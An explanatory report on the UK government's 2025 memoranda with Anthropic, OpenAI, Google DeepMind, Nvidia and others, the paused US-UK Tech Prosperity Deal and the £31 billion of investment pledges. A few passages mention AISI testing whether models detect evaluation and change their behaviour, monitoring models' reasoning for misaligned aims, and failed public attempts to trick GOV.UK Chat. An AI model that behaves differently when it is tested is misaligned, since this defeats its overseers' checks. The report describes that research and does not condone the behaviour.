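# UK government partnerships with frontier AI companies in 2025

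## Why the government sought these agreements and what a memorandum does

In 2025 the UK government signed memoranda of understanding with some of the companies that build the most capable AI, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and with Nvidia, a leading supplier of AI chips. A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of shared intentions that creates no legal obligations. In September the government also signed a technology memorandum with the United States, the Tech Prosperity Deal, and companies announced £31 billion of planned UK investment alongside it.

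These agreements and pledges have little in common legally, though press coverage often grouped them together as "deals". The company memoranda record what a ministry and a firm hope to do together. The Tech Prosperity Deal is an understanding between two governments. The investment pledges are companies' announcements of future spending and may not be backed by contracts.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AI policy, signed the company memoranda. Peter Kyle was technology secretary when DSIT made the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements, and Liz Kendall held the post by the time of the Google DeepMind agreement in December. *The Moving Ministry* (Kattel, 2026) recounts how Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister in July 2026 and split up its work.

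### Growth and a promised law

Before winning the general election of July 2024, Labour promised to regulate the companies it would soon seek as partners. Its manifesto, which Computer Weekly quoted at the time, offered "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", known in the field as "frontier" AI. The large developers had already made voluntary promises about safety. According to *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, Labour meant to give those promises the force of law and make frontier developers release their safety data.

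The wording softened within a fortnight of the election. In the King's Speech of 17 July, which sets out the government's planned laws, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models (Euronews, 2024). UKTN (2024) noted that this fell short of an explicit commitment to introduce a bill.

The growth side of the programme moved faster. Within days of taking office, the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, for a plan to expand the use and production of AI in Britain. The UK government published the resulting *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), with 50 recommendations, on 13 January 2025. In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), ministers agreed to 47 of them, partly agreed to two, and answered the last, on copyright, by pointing to a consultation.

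Much of the plan concerned computing power. Ministers said they would create AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get better access to electricity and help with planning permission. The first was to be at Culham, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, with a data centre that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500. A year later, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reported that the government had designated five zones and, by the department's own assessment, met 38 of the 50 actions.

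Two of Clifford's recommendations led directly to the memoranda. Recommendation 33 called for two-way partnerships with AI suppliers, so that officials could anticipate new technology and suppliers could learn what the public sector wanted. Recommendation 50 called for a new unit with the power to partner with private companies and secure the UK a stake in frontier AI. Ministers expected a few firms to have "outsized global influence", and said the unit might offer its partners a place in the Growth Zones, public data sets, help in moving staff to Britain and introductions to the national security agencies.

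In the same response, under recommendation 23, ministers promised to consult on a law covering "the next generation of the most powerful AI models", with a target date of spring 2025. So in January 2025 partnership and regulation were both official policy, on similar timetables and aimed at many of the same companies. The first partnership followed within five weeks, but as of November 2026 the UK still had no legislation for frontier AI.

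### The AI Security Institute and its new name

The government already worked with these companies through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI's researchers test advanced models for harm they could do or help others do, for instance by hacking computer systems or advising on chemical and biological weapons. They also study whether models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour as a result, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes. By January 2026 the institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models, and ministers had allocated it £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review.

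AISI's results influence the government. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's written statement to the Commons in September 2026, relied on AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

However, AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, and stresses that AISI is not a regulator. The Star reported that AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained. They work under voluntary agreements, and ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have signed them. Companies can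 therefore refuse access, as Anthropic reportedly did in September 2026, 19 months after it became the first company to sign a memorandum, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

That first memorandum became public on 14 February 2025, the same day Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that "Security" would replace "Safety" in the institute's name. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although Kyle said its work "won't change".

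In the same press release, the government announced its agreement with Anthropic and said it wanted similar agreements with other leading AI companies. It credited the agreement to the new Sovereign AI unit, which was set up in response to recommendation 50. Ministers had said in January that the unit's job was to support "national champions", but Anthropic, its first announced partner, is a San Francisco company.

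Critics saw the two announcements as part of a single policy shift. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, a report for Fortune, Meyer (2025) took the institute's revised mission as a sign that Britain was aligning itself with Donald Trump. Earlier that week the UK had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Meyer that the narrower remit risked leaving a whole range of harms unaddressed. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* presented the change as a hint that Britain would seek growth without the burden of regulation.

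The critics were right about bias. Kyle's assurance that nothing would change is hard to accept because, as Meyer pointed out, the institute had invited grant applications on that subject. Kyle replied, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, that other programmes in his department dealt with it. Meyer also suspected that the institute had stopped worrying about AI escaping human control. But in the same letter Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them, and the institute's later work supports this. For example, one of the first joint projects in the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* is to monitor models' written reasoning for signs that their aims have gone wrong. Washington's influence is harder to judge, because the evidence for it is mostly suggestive timing.

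### How a memorandum differs from a contract and a law

When the government buys something, it signs a contract, and procurement law governs how it chooses the supplier. In November 2025 it wanted an AI tool to help planning officers decide applications, so it published a tender, a public notice that describes what the buyer needs and invites firms to bid. Officials then compare the bids, and the department signs a contract with the winner. There are exceptions to open competition, but a department has to justify them. The contract requires the supplier to deliver and the department to pay, and either can go to court if the other does not. A losing bidder can also sue if it believes officials broke the rules. Parliament does not vote on the contract, though MPs can read the notices and public auditors can examine the spending.

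A law does not need the company's agreement. A minister introduces a bill, both Houses of Parliament debate and amend it, and after royal assent it binds everyone it covers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave ministers new powers over data sharing in this way. A frontier AI bill of the kind Labour promised in 2024 would have required developers to hand over safety data even if they objected.

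A memorandum requires little more than two willing signatories. Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Jackson (2025) reported in *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US and China* that Kyle and Sam Altman signed for DSIT and OpenAI. The signatories can be less senior. Chris Bryant, the telecoms minister, and an NVIDIA senior vice-president signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025). That memorandum leaves resources and timelines to "subsequent agreements".

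The Anthropic memorandum and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) end with an identical clause stating that each is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". Either side can withdraw, and neither can sue to enforce the memorandum. Any contract between them, existing or future, is unaffected. This mattered for OpenAI because its models already powered several tools in Humphrey, the civil service's AI assistant, according to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*.

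The clause also covers purchasing, stating that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". This means that signing should not affect who wins a later tender. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), with a Canadian developer, makes the wording clearer by dropping "against". DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is more explicit. Under its terms, the company gains no advantage or disadvantage in any competition, and neither side has to pursue a commercial deal. It also commits no money, so there is no purchase to put out to tender.

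The commitments are worded as loosely as the legal terms. In the OpenAI memorandum, nearly all the specific activities come after the word "may", as in "may include exploring". The word "will" usually introduces a promise to collaborate or to identify opportunities. OpenAI's website accurately describes the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

Parliament has no formal role in these memoranda. They need no vote, and the government can publish the text on its website, as it did here. On 24 February 2025, ten days after Munich, Kyle made a written statement to MPs about the renamed institute, which was repeated in the Lords as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He mentioned partnerships with frontier companies but not the Anthropic memorandum, and MPs who wanted to know more had to ask. By contrast, the government presented its Action Plan response to Parliament as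 a numbered command paper.

### Why sign something that binds nobody?

The government sought these agreements partly because of AISI. If a company can refuse to share a model, the government has a reason to maintain good relations with it, and Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships". A memorandum also suits the early stages of a new technology, because officials cannot write a sensible tender until they know roughly what they want, and talking to developers is one way to find out.

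The agreements also have a signalling purpose. The Australian government describes its own arrangements with AI companies as a way to set expectations, show intent and build relationships. British ministers put more stress on growth, and hoped that further agreements would raise productivity. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* explains the partnership less flatteringly, as something that sounds good for politicians who want to show that Britain is competing in AI but binds nobody. The partnership is not legally binding, but this explanation leaves out the access that AISI can get only with the companies' consent.

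A company gives up very little by signing, and it gains public recognition from a G7 government and regular contact with the officials who may one day buy its products or regulate it. Amodei said in the February press release that he looked forward to exploring how Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, could help government agencies. The procurement clause rules out a formal advantage in later tenders, but a company keeps what it has learned about a department's needs. In the Google DeepMind text, both sides disclaim any intention of creating a conflict of interest in future purchases, which suggests that officials had noticed the problem.

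At least seven memoranda on AI date from 2025. If a text has no signing date, the date below is its publication date. Investment pledges are left out because a pledge is not an agreement between two parties.

| Date | Parties | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2025 | DSIT and Anthropic | Company memorandum |
| 9 June 2025 | DSIT and Nvidia | Company memorandum |
| 16 June 2025 | DSIT and Cohere | Company memorandum |
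| 21 July 2025 | DSIT and OpenAI | Company memorandum |
| 18 September 2025 | UK and US governments | Memorandum between governments |
| 11 December 2025 | DSIT and Google DeepMind | Company memorandum |
| December 2025 | AISI and Google DeepMind | Research memorandum |

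## The agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia

### Anthropic and the GOV.UK assistant

The Anthropic memorandum mainly concerns GOV.UK, the website where people in Britain look up official rules and use public services. DSIT and Anthropic said they were "collaborating to explore" how advanced AI could make both easier, with privacy and public trust among the guiding principles. They also agreed to continue Anthropic's research with AISI into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems.

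The other topics are less specific. The two sides intended to explore uses of AI in science, support for start-ups and universities, and ways of "securing the supply chain for advanced AI", which they did not define. They also planned to use the Economic Index, Anthropic's data on how people use its models, to see how AI is spreading through the economy. The index covers only part of this spread because it leaves out the use of other companies' products. Anthropic did not promise to build a data centre or spend money in Britain.

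The clearest result came almost a year later, in late January 2026, when Anthropic won a government selection process to build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK*). The assistant is planned first for people looking for work. Anthropic says it will give them career advice, help them find training, explain what support they can get and direct them to the right service. It will remember earlier conversations, though users will control what it keeps and can opt out. Anthropic's engineers are to work alongside staff at the Government Digital Service (GDS), the government's in-house technology team, so that civil servants can eventually maintain the system without the company.

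FutureScot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* reported that the pilot would start later in 2026 and that use of the assistant would be voluntary. In March, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that Anthropic was still developing the assistant.

GOV.UK Chat is a separate product that also uses Claude. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built it to answer questions using published government guidance. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, and many of the answers marked inaccurate dealt with only part of a question. Users tried 508 times to trick the system into giving inappropriate or harmful answers, and failed each time. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, slower than GDS wanted.

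These are good results for a public service, but they are little evidence of the memorandum's effect. GDS credited the gain in accuracy to its own data scientists and to better AI models generally, and it named Claude only as the model behind the latest version. The team also reported that 73% of app users found Chat useful, apparently based on only 45 survey responses. GDS then began to offer Chat in the GOV.UK app. Its guidance, *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025), still described Chat as "experimental" in August 2026.

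Critics of the arrangement worry about dependence on American suppliers. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, urged lawmakers to curb the state's "overreliance" on US technology firms, Quinn reported for the technology news site DIGIT. The group argued that a country that gets most of its digital infrastructure from one other country is vulnerable to foreign pressure.

The plan for civil servants to maintain the jobseekers' assistant partly addresses this. They would understand the software and could change it without asking Anthropic, but they would still need a model to run it on, and Anthropic owns Claude. GDS has more freedom with Chat. Its lead product manager said the team chose Claude for its accuracy and speed after testing a range of models, including open-source ones, and regularly reviews the choice.

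### Nvidia's telecoms and skills agreements

DSIT signed two memoranda with Nvidia on 9 June 2025, during London Tech Week. One covers research into AI for telecoms networks, including 6G, the next generation of mobile technology. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI and Advanced Connectivity* (2025), DSIT agrees to connect university researchers with Nvidia. The company "intends" to give a consortium of universities access to computing power, simulation tools, training and AI Aerial, its platform for wireless networks. Researchers might use these to detect faults, save energy or test how a network copes with satellites and fast-moving users. DSIT hoped the work would lead to commercial products and give Britain more influence over international technical standards.

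The other memorandum, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI skills* (2025), sets out plans for a national training programme for everyone from school pupils to mid-career professionals. Nvidia would offer its teaching materials to accredited institutions and work with colleges and universities on qualifications in AI and in GPUs, the type of chip it sells. MLex's *Nvidia to supply tools, training to UK via agreement with government* (2025) noted that the costs were not yet settled.

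The same week, the financial regulator said it would work with Nvidia on an AI "sandbox", a controlled setting where firms can test new products. Nvidia also agreed to support start-ups through an innovation hub run by Barclays, according to NVIDIA's *AI Maker, Not an AI Taker*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised on stage to use the company's resources to support Britain's computing infrastructure and supply of AI talent.

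UKTN asked in *What is in the UK NVIDIA deal* (2025) what the deal committed Nvidia to. The memoranda contain no budget, timetable or number of people to train. A year later, Nvidia published its own account of progress, *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. Nvidia reported that the number of cloud companies planning to install AI infrastructure in Britain had doubled, and that new sites from one of them, Nebius, should reach 65 megawatts in 2027. Those are mostly plans by Nvidia's customers to use its chips, and neither memorandum covers them.

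Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the training. The telecoms memorandum aims partly to share good practice "to maximise the impact of NVIDIA's toolsets". Engineers who learn on one company's tools are likely to prefer them at work. Universities may reasonably accept this in exchange for equipment they could not otherwise afford. The memorandum also calls for open, standardised simulation frameworks, which would make it easier to compare Nvidia's technology with other companies'.

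### Google's offer to replace old technology

Peter Kyle announced the agreement with Google Cloud on 9 July 2025, at the company's conference in London. Google Cloud rents out computing power and storage, so customers do not have to run their own servers. According to the UK government's press release, *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’ legacy*, the company would help public bodies move off outdated systems. These make up more than a quarter of public sector technology, and 70% in some police forces and NHS trusts. Google would also "aim" to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030, and would explore building a single system to monitor cyber-attacks across government.

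The training offer was more modest than one would expect from the number. Google told The Stack, a technology news site, that it would tailor material on Skills Boost, its existing free online platform, and that it had not agreed to any in-person sessions for the public sector. DSIT said the courses would be voluntary.

The government held no tender for its partnership with Google. A government source cited by DESIblitz said the rules did not require one because no money was changing hands. A spokesperson told The Stack that the partnership "sits outside of the Procurement Act" and that any later contract would comply with the Act in full. The spokesperson also said that, in return for its help, Google would gain "a visible position in the public sector market" as a strategic partner. That position has commercial value even though nobody paid for it.

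Critics called the agreement "dangerously naive" and warned of lock-in, which means dependence on a supplier that has become too costly to leave. A hospital that moves its records to one company's cloud and trains its staff on that company's tools may find it slow and expensive to switch, and the supplier can then raise its prices. According to The Stack, the Guardian compared the agreement with Palantir's arrival in government. Palantir, an American data company, began work for the government in 2020 for £1, and in 2023 it won a £330 million contract for an NHS data platform. The example shows why a company might give its services away at first, but not that anyone broke the rules, since Palantir won the contract in open competition.

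Some campaigners also accused ministers of handing public data to Google. The Stack examined that claim and found that it appeared to be unfounded.

Kyle (2025) answered in *Peter Kyle’s speech at Google Cloud Summit London* that the public sector was already locked in by contracts signed decades ago, which trapped its data on old servers while suppliers raised the price every year. He said moving to the cloud would let public bodies "more freely explore the wider market". He also argued that hundreds of police forces, hospitals and councils, which together spent £21 billion a year on technology, had been negotiating alone without the experience to get a good price, and that the government could demand better terms by negotiating for all of them. He responded to the charge that he was too close to big technology companies by saying that meeting them was his job.

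Kyle's argument is strongest on competition. Amazon dominates the government's cloud market. According to The Stack, public bodies had bought £365 million of services from Amazon and £1 million from Google under one purchasing framework, G-Cloud 13. A stronger Google could give them a real alternative. However, Kyle did not say on what terms they could later leave Google, and moving from old servers to a new cloud does not by itself prevent lock-in.

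Google's business with the government grew. Computer Weekly's *UK government signs deal with Google Cloud to upskill 100,000 civil servants* put the company's public contracts since 2023 at £11.1 million or more. By the end of October 2025, Google had a £400 million contract with the Ministry of Defence, according to CPBML (2025), the website of a small communist party that opposed the partnership. The timing does not prove that the July agreement helped Google win the contract.

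The promise that later contracts would follow procurement law is also only partly reassuring, because public bodies often use the law's exceptions to competition. *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026), an article by the campaign group Good Law Project, cites data from the procurement intelligence firm Sell to State. The data suggest that public bodies have signed more than 280 AI contracts without any competitive process since Labour took office, and another 42 with only limited competition. The figures cover all suppliers, so they do not show how many of these contracts went to Google or the other companies with memoranda.

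### The later memorandum with Google DeepMind

In December 2025 Google DeepMind signed a broader and more detailed 36-month memorandum with DSIT. For public services, the company agreed to explore a version of its Gemini models for government departments and "seek to develop" another based on England's national curriculum.

The promises on science and security are firmer. British scientists "will receive priority access" to several research tools, including AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. Google DeepMind also commits to giving AISI priority technical access to its frontier models, and to sharing information on AI's economic effects and on signs that AI progress is speeding up. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda contain no promise of access to models.

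The AI Security Institute (AISI) signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind at the same time. AISI said the memorandum would allow them to share data and ideas and publish work together, including research on how AI affects the labour market. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), also describes the agreement as a programme of basic safety and security research.

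The memorandum rules out any processing of personal data between the two sides without a separate agreement, but provides for work to identify data sets that AI could use for science, for instance in fusion energy. In February 2026 a peer asked who would oversee access to these data sets and how the government would document it. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that work on many of the commitments, including this one, was "still in its early phases". Her answer, which Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2026) reproduces from the official record, did not name anyone responsible for oversight.

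In March, Narayan told Parliament that Google DeepMind would open its first automated research laboratory in Britain that year (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

### OpenAI, public data and the missing trials

In a memorandum of 21 July 2025, DSIT and OpenAI agreed to look for uses of advanced AI across the public and private sectors, with possible projects in justice, defence and security, and education technology. OpenAI would also help identify ways to meet the infrastructure goals of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and might take part in AI Growth Zones. Its work with AISI might expand to include joint safety research, the development of safeguards and a new programme for sharing technical information.

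The main objection was about public data. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, called the agreement with OpenAI "very thin on detail". In Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal*, she asked for openness about what public data OpenAI could use to train its models, and for assurance that the data would stay in the UK under British data protection law. Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove said the government held a "treasure trove" of data that would be commercially valuable to OpenAI.

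DSIT replied that the partnership "does not give OpenAI access to government datasets" and that any future decision would go through the usual processes. Narayan repeated this to Parliament in September, in an answer that Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025) reproduces. He added that the memorandum did not commit the government to any spending and that the data protection regulator kept its powers to investigate.

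The memorandum grants no access to data. If a department later used OpenAI's products on its own files, OpenAI's access to them would depend on the terms of the agreement covering that use.

Eight months after the signing, it was unclear whether the memorandum had produced any results. *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that Valliance, an AI consultancy, had sent DSIT a freedom of information request. It asked when the public might see some value from the partnership, which problems the government had chosen to work on first, and how many projects had got beyond the experimental stage. The department answered that it had "not undertaken any trials" under the memorandum, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). Tarek Nseir, a co-founder of Valliance, which has an interest in faster adoption of AI, said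 that public trust would erode if flagship partnerships produced no visible progress.

The government could cite the Ministry of Justice's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) announced an agreement with the ministry in October 2025 and described it as building on the July memorandum. ITPro's *OpenAI announces UK data residency plans as Sam Altman hails ‘fourfold’ increase* reported that 2,500 of the ministry's staff would get ChatGPT, after a pilot in which it saved time on writing, legal work and document analysis. Business customers could also have OpenAI store their data in the UK, which met one of Onwurah's concerns, at least for those who chose to.

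OpenAI did gain users in government, but through a separate memorandum with the Ministry of Justice, which Computer Weekly's *Ministry of Justice’s OpenAI deal paves way to sovereign AI* reported. The July agreement may have helped bring that about, although OpenAI already supplied models for the civil service's Humphrey tools before it signed anything with DSIT.

### How the wording compares with the results

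In March 2026 an MP asked whether DSIT had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan named none in his reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He instead gave examples of work in progress, namely the GOV.UK assistant and a project in which OpenAI and the Ministry of Justice were helping businesses with AI innovation. He also said that AISI had helped OpenAI and Anthropic each find dozens of vulnerabilities, which the companies fixed before releasing the models.

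The firmness of the wording was a poor guide to what followed. Anthropic and DSIT promised only to "explore" better online services, yet that led to a supplier being chosen and a product being developed. OpenAI and DSIT said they "will collaborate to identify opportunities", but DSIT ran no trials in the first seven months. The outcomes differed because the government had a particular service in mind for GOV.UK and ran a process to choose who would build it. Neither memorandum reserved any work for the company that signed it. Engadget pointed out in July 2025 that ministers could still choose Claude if Anthropic made them an offer.

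The security commitments that used "will" mostly covered work that was already under way. Anthropic agreed to "continue" its research with AISI, and OpenAI to consider "expanding" an existing partnership, so the fixes that Narayan cited might well have happened without either memorandum. The wording also did not guarantee that cooperation would last, and Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from AISI in September 2026. Google DeepMind's promise of priority access is more specific, so a breach would be easier to spot, but AISI could not enforce that promise either.

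DSIT, the ministry that was meant to follow up these promises, also no longer exists. By September 2026 Narayan was working from the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the address on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The Google DeepMind memorandum, which DSIT signed on behalf of the Crown, is due to run until December 2028.

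## The US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal and its investment pledges

The British and American governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, during Donald Trump's state visit. It covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. The deal depends on progress in a separate trade negotiation, unlike DSIT's memoranda with companies. The United States paused it within three months.

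### What the memorandum contains

Most of the AI provisions concern research. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, US and UK science agencies intend to run joint programmes on AI for biotechnology, precision medicine and fusion energy. They may fund projects together and allocate time on publicly funded research computers. NASA and the UK Space Agency plan to develop AI models for missions to the Moon and Mars.

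The governments also intend to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". American companies have much more of that stack to sell, though the aim sounds even-handed. Another aim is "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", a phrase that usually implies light regulation. The text does not define the phrase, and it neither mentions nor rules out a frontier AI law.

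AISI is to work more closely on safety with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They would develop better ways to measure what advanced models can do, help set standards and exchange staff.

None of these AI plans has a target or a deadline, but the nuclear section includes reviews of reactor designs within two years, site licences within one year, and an end to the use of Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028.

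Like the company memoranda, the deal is not legally binding. It also commits neither government to spend money. Either government can leave by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless they agree on another date. The governments planned to set up a working group of ministers within six months and review progress within a year, but both periods start only when the deal becomes "operative".

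The memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal, the tariff agreement that the two countries reached in May 2025. The memorandum does not specify how much progress is substantive or who decides.

### How Washington paused it

In December 2025 British officials confirmed that the United States had paused the memorandum. Britain's Digital Services Tax, online safety rules and food standards frustrated American officials, according to *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (Smout, 2025).

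The Digital Services Tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to firms with more than £500 million in worldwide revenue from these services and more than £25 million of it from UK users, so most of the firms that pay it are American. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children. Britain's food rules keep out some American farm products.

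City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* linked the pause to the Autumn Budget a few weeks earlier, in which the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, kept the digital tax, which raises about £800 million a year. The Budget was probably only one cause, because a British official, who called the pause "hardball negotiating", told the newspaper that Washington was also pressing for changes to food standards and industrial regulation.

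The clause made this easy because Washington did not have to withdraw or give notice. It could take the view that the tariff agreement had not made enough progress, and it had some grounds for doing so. Smout reported that implementation had been slow and talks on steel had stalled, although the two sides had recently agreed a framework on medicines. The United States could have stopped cooperating without the clause, because nothing in the memorandum was binding. But the clause gave it a reason, in a text Britain had signed, to delay joint research on cancer and fusion until a dispute about tax and beef was settled.

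British ministers insisted that they would not negotiate away digital rules or the tax. Peter Kyle, by then the trade secretary, had just met senior American trade officials in Washington, and both sides agreed to continue talks in January. City AM reported that during negotiations that spring, British officials had already looked for ways to soften the tax's effect on American companies without reducing the total it raised.

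### The talks since February 2026

Talks on the memorandum restarted in February 2026 but remained stuck on the tax and online safety, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). In February 2025, Trump had ordered officials to investigate foreign taxes and regulations that discriminated against American firms, and to respond with tariffs. His administration later threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

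In June 2026 Kyle proposed a similar deal with the European Union and said that the American one had led to £300 billion of commercial activity across the Atlantic, as Martuscelli (2026) reported in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*. A paused memorandum with no budget seems unlikely to have done that. The figure is also twice the entire American investment package announced during the state visit, which Prolific North described in *Thousands of Northern jobs promised in record-breaking £150bn US investment package*. That package included projects that had little to do with the memorandum, such as converting two Boeing aircraft in Birmingham for the US Air Force.

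Before becoming prime minister in July, Andy Burnham suggested that he would enforce regulation more firmly and drop his predecessor's "tech boosterism". Days before he took office, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump's officials that he would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

In August his government said it was willing to discuss the Digital Services Tax. Kirkwood notes that Politico reported ministers did not intend simply to scrap the tax, but would replace it once countries had agreed "a global solution". This was a limited concession, since the tax would stay in place until many other governments reached a deal. Campaigners still urged Burnham in September not to trade the tax away. He met Trump in New York that month, but in late October Britain still had the tax and Kirkwood described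 the memorandum's revival as only partial.

The governments could work together on AI without the memorandum. In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence and the US Department of Defense announced a separate partnership on AI and autonomous systems (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026). Its aims include protecting critical infrastructure and developing military systems that both countries' forces can use together.

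### What made up the £31 billion

The memorandum does not mention the companies' investment pledges. The pledges became linked to the deal because ministers announced them together in the UK government's press release *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, two days before the deal was signed. The press release described the pledges as a sign that the deal was "already bearing fruit".

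The table lists the pledges with a stated value, followed by Stargate UK, which had none. "Unconfirmed" means the spending may have gone ahead but its progress is unclear.

| Company | Amount | Purpose | Period | Status at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | Cloud and AI infrastructure, and running its UK business | 2025–2028 | Partly under way; withdrew from Loughton in October 2026 |
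| Google | £5 billion | Waltham Cross data centre, research and engineering | Two years | Data centre opened in September 2025; the rest unconfirmed |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | Data centres, including one in Scotland | Not stated | Unconfirmed |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion | Expanding its UK business and research | To 2030 | Unconfirmed |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire | Not stated | Unconfirmed |
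| BlackRock | £500 million | Data centres, including one west of London | Not stated | Unconfirmed |
| Scale AI | £39 million | Larger London headquarters and more staff | Two years | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale | None given | Stargate UK | First chips in early 2026 | Paused in April 2026 |

The pledges with a stated value total about £31.4 billion. Ministers said the £31 billion came from American companies, but the total exceeds that figure only if it includes the pledge from AI Pathfinder, a British company.

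Microsoft accounts for 70% of the £31 billion total. According to its announcement, half of its money was for building infrastructure and half for existing operations, including a workforce of 6,000. Roughly a third of the total would therefore fund a business that was already in Britain. Google's £5 billion also included research and engineering. At most, about £19 billion of the total was for data centres and other infrastructure.

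The pledges add up to £31 billion without Stargate UK. The government announced both in the same press release, and the £31 billion is often mistaken for the project's cost. Stargate UK's pause in April 2026 was a serious setback for the government's plans, but it did not remove £31 billion of investment.

Private spending did not stop when Washington paused the memorandum, because the companies' plans did not legally depend on it. City AM called the deal a "£31bn vote of confidence", and headlines like Reuters' "$40 billion technology deal" also gave the impression that they did. Hardman (2026) reports in *Building the foundations of the UK’s intelligence economy* that, six months after the pause, Microsoft had almost finished new data centres in Acton, west London, and Newport, south Wales. Hardman runs Microsoft in the UK and had reason to present its spending favourably, but two nearly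 complete buildings are good evidence that the work had continued.

### The North East's £30 billion

In the same week, the government announced an AI Growth Zone in the North East and said it could attract up to £30 billion of private investment. This figure measures something different from the £31 billion total for the company pledges.

The UK government's press release *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* split the £30 billion into £10 billion that Blackstone, an American investment firm, had "already committed" to a data-centre site near Blyth and £20 billion of "potential" investment from future partners. In the same release, Blackstone's European chairman more cautiously called the £10 billion "projected investment".

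The £20 billion was DSIT's estimate of how much investment it would take to use the site's power supply, not a total of offers. AInauten's *OpenAI's apparent failure to visit key site raises questions over UK investment* summarises a July 2026 Guardian report that the figure reflected what the site would need and that no partners had committed the money. Such an estimate can help officials plan, because they can work out roughly what the buildings and equipment would cost from the number of chips the site's electricity could support. But it does not show that anyone wants to pay for them. In the headline, the government combined this estimate with Blackstone's plans into a single sum.

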